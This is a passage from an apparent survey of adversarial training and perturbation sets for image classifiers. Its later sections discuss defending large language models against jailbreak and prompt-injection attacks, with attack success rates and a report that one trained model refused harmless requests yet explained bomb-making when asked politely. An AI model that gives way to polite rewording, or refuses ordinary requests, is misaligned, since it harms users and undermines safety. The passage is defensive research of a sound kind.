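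### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed what their label says. The small human study from the discussion of radii tested this. Of the 2,629 attacked images that the best network misclassified, 727 failed the study's test for still matching their label. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong label, such as "dog" for an image that originally showed a horse. The others had become too unclear to recognise.

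Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy on the whole test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would get the other 7,371 attacked images right. People must then have been right on about 64% of the images that fooled the network, but they had also misread some of the originals. If the reported 25% fall in accuracy from originals to attacked images means percentage points, the attack accounts for about 660 errors in 10,000 images. That is close to the 727 images that failed the test, so the attack probably spoils nearer 7% of images than 10%.

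It could also be higher, because nobody checked the images on which the attack failed. If an attack turned a cat into something like a dog and the network still answered "cat", the benchmark counted the answer as correct. This is the same invariance error found on MNIST, and a study of only the network's failures can't detect it. The human figure and the predicted plateau are both 90%, but each is uncertain enough that their agreement is weak evidence for either.

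Even so, the study changes how we should read the leaderboard. Removing the 727 images raises the best network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people to 96.5%. More than a quarter of the network's apparent failures were images that no longer clearly showed the labelled object. That proportion should grow as networks improve, because an attack on a better network has to change more of what people look at. Attacks used in training can also produce such images. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looked partly like a dog after an ordinary ten-step attack, and the network would have learned to call it a horse.

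Later evidence supports this only weakly. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes attacks on Fort's own defence, which combines several image resolutions and layers, with each change kept within 8/255. Fort showed two of the successful attacks to a lecture audience and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network had. Two hand-picked images and an informal poll can't establish how often this happens.

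*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and reports that the gains from more data level off logarithmically. The quality of the data and the size of the network mattered more than the type of training. The logarithmic gains agree with the slow progress that the CIFAR-10 formulas predict, but they don't test the plateau, and no network on the leaderboard has come close enough to the plateau to test it.

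### What a smaller radius can fix

Reducing the radius removes harmful changes from the ball. For any one photograph, a radius below ε*(x) excludes every change that turns it into another class, and a somewhat smaller radius also excludes changes that make it unrecognisable. On MNIST, reducing the radius from 0.4 to 0.3 lowered the success rate of hand-made attacks from 88% to 26%. But training normally uses one radius for the whole dataset, so the radius has to suit the most easily altered images, such as those in which the labelled object is small. A radius that is safe for them will be needlessly small for the rest. Networks trained at radii below 0.1 still ignored some larger changes that matter to people, so a safe radius limits this error but may not eliminate it.

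Shifts, rotations, fog and general changes of brightness have larger norms than many changes that replace the object, so any ball large enough to contain them also contains many of those replacements. A ball small enough to exclude changes that replace the object can't stop a network from relying on large, visible cues that people don't use, such as the blue sky behind horses or the colour blobs that predict ImageNet classes, because a change too small to alter the horse is generally too small to alter the sky.

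For shaping features, a radius that is too small seems better than one that is too large. When the ball leaves out a harmless change, the network usually loses only the benefit of training on it, although it can lose more, as with fog. When the ball includes a harmful change, the network learns a wrong label. Most of the benefit to transferred features also appeared at very small radii in Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. To cover the large harmless changes as well, a designer needs a set with a different shape.

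## Building perturbation sets closer to human judgement

A better perturbation set would contain many of the changes that people ignore, including large ones such as shifts and fog, and very few that alter what a photograph shows. An attack would have to search the set fast enough to run on every training batch. Since nobody can list all harmless changes in advance, training on the set would also need to help with changes it leaves out. Researchers have tried joining several simple sets, measuring distance with a neural network instead of a norm, and learning the set from examples. Each attempt improves on the norm ball in some way, but none meets all these requirements.

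### How far a norm ball already reaches

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measured how well a network resists kinds of change not used in its training. The study withheld six attacks: l1 changes, smooth warping, changes to the frequencies in which the JPEG format stores an image, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Each attack optimises its change against the network. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes.

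Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the score for an attack A compares the network M with networks trained on A itself:

$$\text{score}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of } M \text{ under } A \text{ at strength } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training on } A \text{, at strength } \varepsilon_k}.$$

The table shows results for ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate under the attack as a network trained on that attack. The last column averages the scores over the six withheld attacks.

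| Training set | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | l2 score | Withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| l-infinity 16/255 and l2 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Training on an l2 ball also protects against many perturbations outside it. It helped substantially against every withheld attack except fog, which the l-infinity network of Mądry and colleagues also handled poorly. Choosing the radius by performance on the training attack alone would be a mistake, because raising the l-infinity radius from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the l-infinity score but made the network worse at everything else.

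Training on random changes also helps, though less. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a ResNet-50's score on the withheld attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly raised its clean accuracy. A more elaborate perturbation set is worth using only if it beats the l2 ball on such a test.

### Joining several sets

The obvious way to cover more changes is to let the adversary choose from several sets. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write Sᵢ(x) for the versions of image x that set i allows, and train on the worst version from any set:

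$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\;\max_{x'\in S_i(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

Their alternative replaces the maximum over i with an average, so the network trains on the worst version from every set.

Robustness to one perturbation set can rule out robustness to another. In the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, an l-infinity adversary of radius 0.06 can reverse all 10,000 weak features but barely changes the reliable one. An l1 adversary of radius 2 can reverse the reliable feature but would need a radius of 600 to reverse the weak ones. The l-infinity adversary can therefore turn an input from class +1 into one with a positive reliable feature and negative weak ones, and the l1 adversary can produce an input that looks the same from class −1. No classifier can label both correctly, so any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least one half. Tramèr and Boneh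 prove a similar, slightly weaker result for l-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts.

The conflict between perturbation types is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's networks kept 71.0% accuracy when trained and tested with an l-infinity ball of radius 4/255, and 66.2% with an l1 ball of radius 7.8. A single network can't do better than 66.2% against both. The network trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image reached 61.1%, so defending against both lowered accuracy by about five points. These networks classified every attacked training image correctly, which suggests that part of the loss comes from overfitting and might shrink with more data.

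*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* improves the search by considering every norm at each step of a single attack, rather than running a separate PGD attack for each norm and comparing the results. From the current perturbation, the attack takes one trial step per norm, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for radii of 0.03 (l-infinity), 0.5 (l2) and 12 (l1).

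| Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Worst of three separate attacks | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average of three separate attacks | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Combined search | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

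With the combined search, the network lost 2.7 points of l-infinity robustness compared with the specialist and gained 2.7 points of l2 robustness. On MNIST, the same method reduced robustness on all three norms, most of all on l-infinity, where accuracy fell from 90.3% to 62.7%. Training on a union therefore usually reduces robustness to some of its members, but not always to all of them. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still listed the conflict between norms among the main limitations of adversarial training.

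Training on a union of perturbation types also gives weak protection against attacks that mix those types or fall outside them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on l-infinity changes and on rotations with shifts, and it kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could use either. When the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, combining attacks in this way lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Kang and colleagues' joint training, in the last row of their table, used twice the computation of l2 training and gained 0.2 points on the withheld attacks. Each type added to the union increases the computation needed for separate attacks, and there are always more types to add.

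### Balls in a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, keep the ball but measure distance with LPIPS. Let φ(x) be a network's activations in all its layers, scaled so that neither their overall strength nor the size of a layer matters. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\tilde x,y)\Big].$$

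The shape of this ball depends on a whole network, so no simple formula can move an image back to its edge. The training attack instead maximises the loss minus a penalty, λ·max(0, distance − ε), which is zero inside the ball and grows linearly with distance outside it. Some training images end up beyond the limit, but training is nearly as fast as with a norm ball.

The network that measures distance can be a fixed AlexNet or the network being trained. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both on ImageNet-100 and tested the resulting models against l-infinity, l2, JPEG, warping and recolouring attacks, none of which they had used to train those models.

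| Training set | Clean | l2 attack | Warping | Worst of five attacks | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity ball | 81.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| l2 ball | 75.3% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual ball, AlexNet | 75.7% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Perceptual ball, own activations | 72.6% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

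The AlexNet row shows the clearest improvement over the l2 ball in this section. The network is as accurate on clean images and as robust to l2 attacks, and it resists the worst of the five attacks twice as often. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that an l2 ball large enough to cover every kind of attack would be enormous, whereas LPIPS gives similar distances to changes that are similarly visible. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training also beat training on the worst of four attacks (27.8% against 21.4%), although the union-trained network was trained on all four. Perceptual training took a quarter of the time, but its clean accuracy was 71.6%, more than 12 points below that of union training.

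In the last column, a stronger attack within a perceptual ball defeats even the networks trained on such a ball almost every time. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, so altered labels probably don't explain the failures. Perceptual training apparently helps but remains far from solving its own objective.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS distance matches human perception by showing participants 2,800 pairs of images, each for a second, and asking whether the two images were the same or different. Across kinds and strengths of attack, the share of pairs that people called different had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance. This supports LPIPS as a measure of how visible a change is. It is weaker evidence about whether a change alters the correct label, since a person can notice fog at once and still see a dog. A perturbation set limited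 to unnoticeable changes excludes, by design, visible but harmless ones, such as a sticker on a wall.

A correlation on typical attacks also doesn't guarantee that every image in the ball looks close to the original. AlexNet is a standard network, and Engstrom and colleagues found that images that look completely different can have nearly the same representation in such a network. This is less of a problem for LPIPS than for a distance based on the last layer alone, because LPIPS includes the early layers, whose activations constrain the image much more tightly. But an attack could still find images that AlexNet places close together and a person would not. Measuring distance with a robust network, as the work on perceptual geodesics does, might reduce this error.

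### Sets learned from examples

People can often collect harmless changes even when they can't describe them. Anyone can photograph a room in the morning and again at dusk. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator g on such pairs. It takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a code, and outputs a changed version of x. The perturbation set is everything the generator can produce from a small code:

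$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\lVert z\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

The ball now lies in the space of codes. Ordinary l2 PGD can search it by taking gradient steps on z, so the method needs no new attack. The image may move far in l2 norm if the examples do.

Wong and Kolter propose two measures of a perturbation set's quality. The first is the distance from a real changed image x̃ to the closest image in the set. The second is the average distance from x̃ to images drawn at random from the set. This average should be small if the set is to supply extra training data. They prove that their generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, makes both distances small if it is trained well enough.

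Neither measure tests whether the set contains harmful changes. A set of every possible image would score perfectly on the first. The second would give that set a worse score, but it measures only the average case, and an adversary doesn't pick images at random.

In their main experiment, each pair was a CIFAR-10 image with and without one of 12 corruptions, such as blur, fog and pixelation. The table includes accuracy on three corruptions that they left out of training, and worst-case accuracy within the learned set at two radii.

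| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Withheld corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| l2 ball | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst case in the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

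Adversarial training on the learned set lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 for the l2 ball, and did far better on corrupted images. Training on random samples from the set worked equally well except against an adversary, so most of that benefit came from the generator rather than the worst-case search. For someone who wants tolerance of ordinary fog and blur, sampling would be enough and would take much less compute.

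The generator that defined the training set also supplied the test attacks, so the worst-case columns measure robustness only to fog as that generator produces it. The three withheld corruptions were another kind of weather, another blur and another digital effect, so they closely resembled the training ones.

Wong and Kolter also learned a set of lighting changes from 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lights, and trained networks to label the material at every point of a picture. Under the worst lighting in the learned set, adversarial training gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. On the real relit photographs, direct training was better, at 45.2% against 41.7%. When the examples already cover the changes that matter, training on them directly can work better than training against a generator fitted to them.

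Other generative methods don't need pairs, which are laborious to collect. Wong and Kolter describe work by Sven Gowal and colleagues, who trained an image generator to separate an object's identity from everything else that varies, and by Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, who trained a network to translate images from one dataset into the style of another. But without pairs, the training data doesn't specify which variations are harmless, and Wong and Kolter object that it isn't obvious what Gowal's set will contain. Reznik and colleagues' search through BigGAN's codes found images of several classes, so changing a generator's code can change the class of the image. Kang and colleagues left generative models out of their test because earlier attacks of that kind were weak, unstable or limited to simple images.

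All learned perturbation sets miss the kinds of variation that their training data lacks. If a generator is trained on rooms under 25 lights, nothing in its training would lead it to produce a convincing sunset, and the set learned from mostly daytime streets will exclude night scenes.

### Small changes to word embeddings

A small l2 distance is a rough guide to whether two images look alike to people, but text has no equivalent measure. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve it without sharing a word with the original. Words are also discrete, so a sentence can't be changed in small steps along a gradient.

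A language network's first operation, however, is to replace each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that it has learned for that word. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, apply the one-step l2 attack to these numbers. If s is the list of all the embeddings in a text, and g is the gradient of log p(y | s) with respect to s, the change is

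$$r=-\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}.$$

"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" rescales the word embeddings to a fixed mean and variance. Otherwise, the network could make a perturbation of limited size insignificant by learning very large embeddings. Images don't have this problem because training can't change the pixels.

On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. A version that penalises any change in the prediction, like the KL term in TRADES, doesn't need labels, and it reached 5.91% with 50,000 additional unlabelled reviews. Random noise of the same size reduced the error less, to 7.20% with labelled reviews only and 6.78% with the unlabelled reviews added. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reimplemented the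 methods and found a similar advantage, 6.12% against 6.74% for noise. The label-free version can increase the error where labelled text is scarce, as it did on a set of one-sentence reviews, from 17.9% to 19.1%.

Accuracy on unchanged inputs went up, whereas for photographs it usually falls. The ball is small enough to explain some of this. An average IMDB review has 239 words with 256 numbers each, so after rescaling its embeddings have a total length of about √(239 × 256) = 247. A radius of 5, which worked well, moves each word by about 2% of its length if spread evenly. In the network without adversarial training, "good" and "bad" had a cosine distance of 0.36, so two words of typical length would be roughly 14 apart. Even an adversary that used its whole radius on one word could not move "good" to "bad".

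The ball around a review contains no other review, so nobody could submit the perturbed inputs inside it. Miyato and colleagues therefore offer the method only as a regulariser, not as a defence. But adversarial training did change what the network learned. "Bad" had been the third-closest word to "good", presumably because the two appear in the same places in sentences, and it became the nineteenth. When a small step from "good" towards "bad" could change the prediction, training can make the prediction more stable by moving the two words apart. People would endorse this separation by meaning, but it came from the labels, not from the shape of the ball.

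### Embeddings and activations in large language models

Attackers became relevant again with large language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wording that gets past the refusal. R2D2, an adversarial training method by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, searches for such wording during training. Each search takes 2,570 forward and backward passes. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replace this search with ten steps in embedding space, which take 20 passes.

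Their adversary may move the embedding of every token (a word or piece of a word) by an l2 distance of up to ε, and it looks for the change δ that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ most likely. The model then trains to give a refusal y instead:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]+\text{loss on ordinary conversations}.$$

The last term keeps the model from refusing everything. A second method drops that term and instead compares the model with its original version. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles are about 1.4 times that length apart, so these perturbations would also fall far short of another token's embedding.

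Robustness to these small steps nevertheless carried over to real text. PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 10% of the time on Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, after embedding training, and 40% of the time after R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues trained a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, with their second method, and it resisted every attack in the main comparison. The same fine-tuning without an adversary gave no robustness, so the inner search matters. The procedure took about 300 times less computation than R2D2.

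The tests used only 40 harmful requests, and PAIR still succeeded often on two of the models trained with the first method. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under text attacks, but their p-value is consistent with a comparison of only about four models.

Larger radii made the models more robust but less useful. The training requests were also mostly blunt commands, and the models partly learned to refuse that style. After R2D2 training, Zephyr would refuse "Tell me a story" but explain how to build a bomb when asked politely. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless requests. Making a request polite changes it far more than any small perturbation ball allows, so nothing in the objective discouraged the models from relying on politeness. An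 image classifier might rely on the blue sky behind horses in the same way.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies why robustness to embeddings that no real text produces should help against real text. It uses a simplified attention model in which the adversary perturbs the input's embedding. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this analysis helps explain the protection against harmful prompts and suggests an extra penalty that improves training. The same paper describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some real text attacks to the embedding attacks with similar compute.

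Recent evidence from a related task is less favourable to embedding training. *SecPO* (2026) trains models to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. It tested six versions of embedding training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed collection of written attacks. The six versions inserted ten adjustable embeddings into the text instead of perturbing every token, so the result isn't a direct test of Xhonneux and colleagues' ball. But it does show that training on good examples of real text can work better than a low-compute search in embedding space.

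The adversary can also act deeper in the network. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), perturb the activations of hidden layers and treat embeddings as the first such layer. Xhonneux and colleagues summarise the result for text as mixed, because the training only sometimes made a model more likely to forget triggers planted in its training data. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies the approach to harmful behaviours that are hard to remove. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses a related method that needs less compute. It adds random changes to chosen layers for 20 training steps, then blends the parameters with those of the original model to limit the damage.

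Perturbing hidden layers is attractive because a paraphrase may be close to the original there even when its words are very different. A small l2 ball around a photograph is meant to contain only images that people would see as the same, and anyone can check this by looking at them. People can't check a ball around a hidden activation this way, because they don't perceive activations, and many points in the ball may not correspond to any text. Using such a ball means guessing that nearby activations deserve the same response. If the guess is wrong and the ball stretches from a harmful request to a harmless one, training will teach the model to refuse both. This may explain some of the usefulness lost at larger radii, though nobody has separated it from other side effects of fine-tuning.

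### How to judge a proposed set

The failures above suggest an order of work for anyone with a new perturbation set.

1. Before training, put aside several kinds of harmless change that differ in nature, not just in strength, and use none of them for tuning. Fog held back from a set that includes snow is a weak test.
2. Look for harmful changes inside the set. Attack a robust network, and separately push each image towards one of another class as far as the set allows, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits. Ask people who haven't seen the originals what each image shows, not whether it looks altered. Include images on which the network kept its answer, to catch invariance errors. If none of 300 randomly chosen images gets a new label, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.
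3. Measure coverage with real pairs, such as two photographs of one object taken moments apart. For each pair that people label alike, find how close the set comes to the second photograph. Repeat this with pairs that people label differently. A set that reaches both equally well is merely large.
4. After training, attack with many more steps than training used. If accuracy keeps falling, the network never met the worst of the set, whatever its definition promises.
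5. Test on the withheld changes at several strengths, alone and in combination, and count an image as correct only if it survives them all. Compare the result with an l2-trained network of similar clean accuracy, because a set can otherwise look good simply by giving up more accuracy.

Perturbed embeddings and activations aren't readable, so for these balls the second step has to use text instead. People can write paraphrases that keep a harmful request harmful, and near-copies that are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model trained on a sensible ball should refuse the paraphrases and answer the near-copies.
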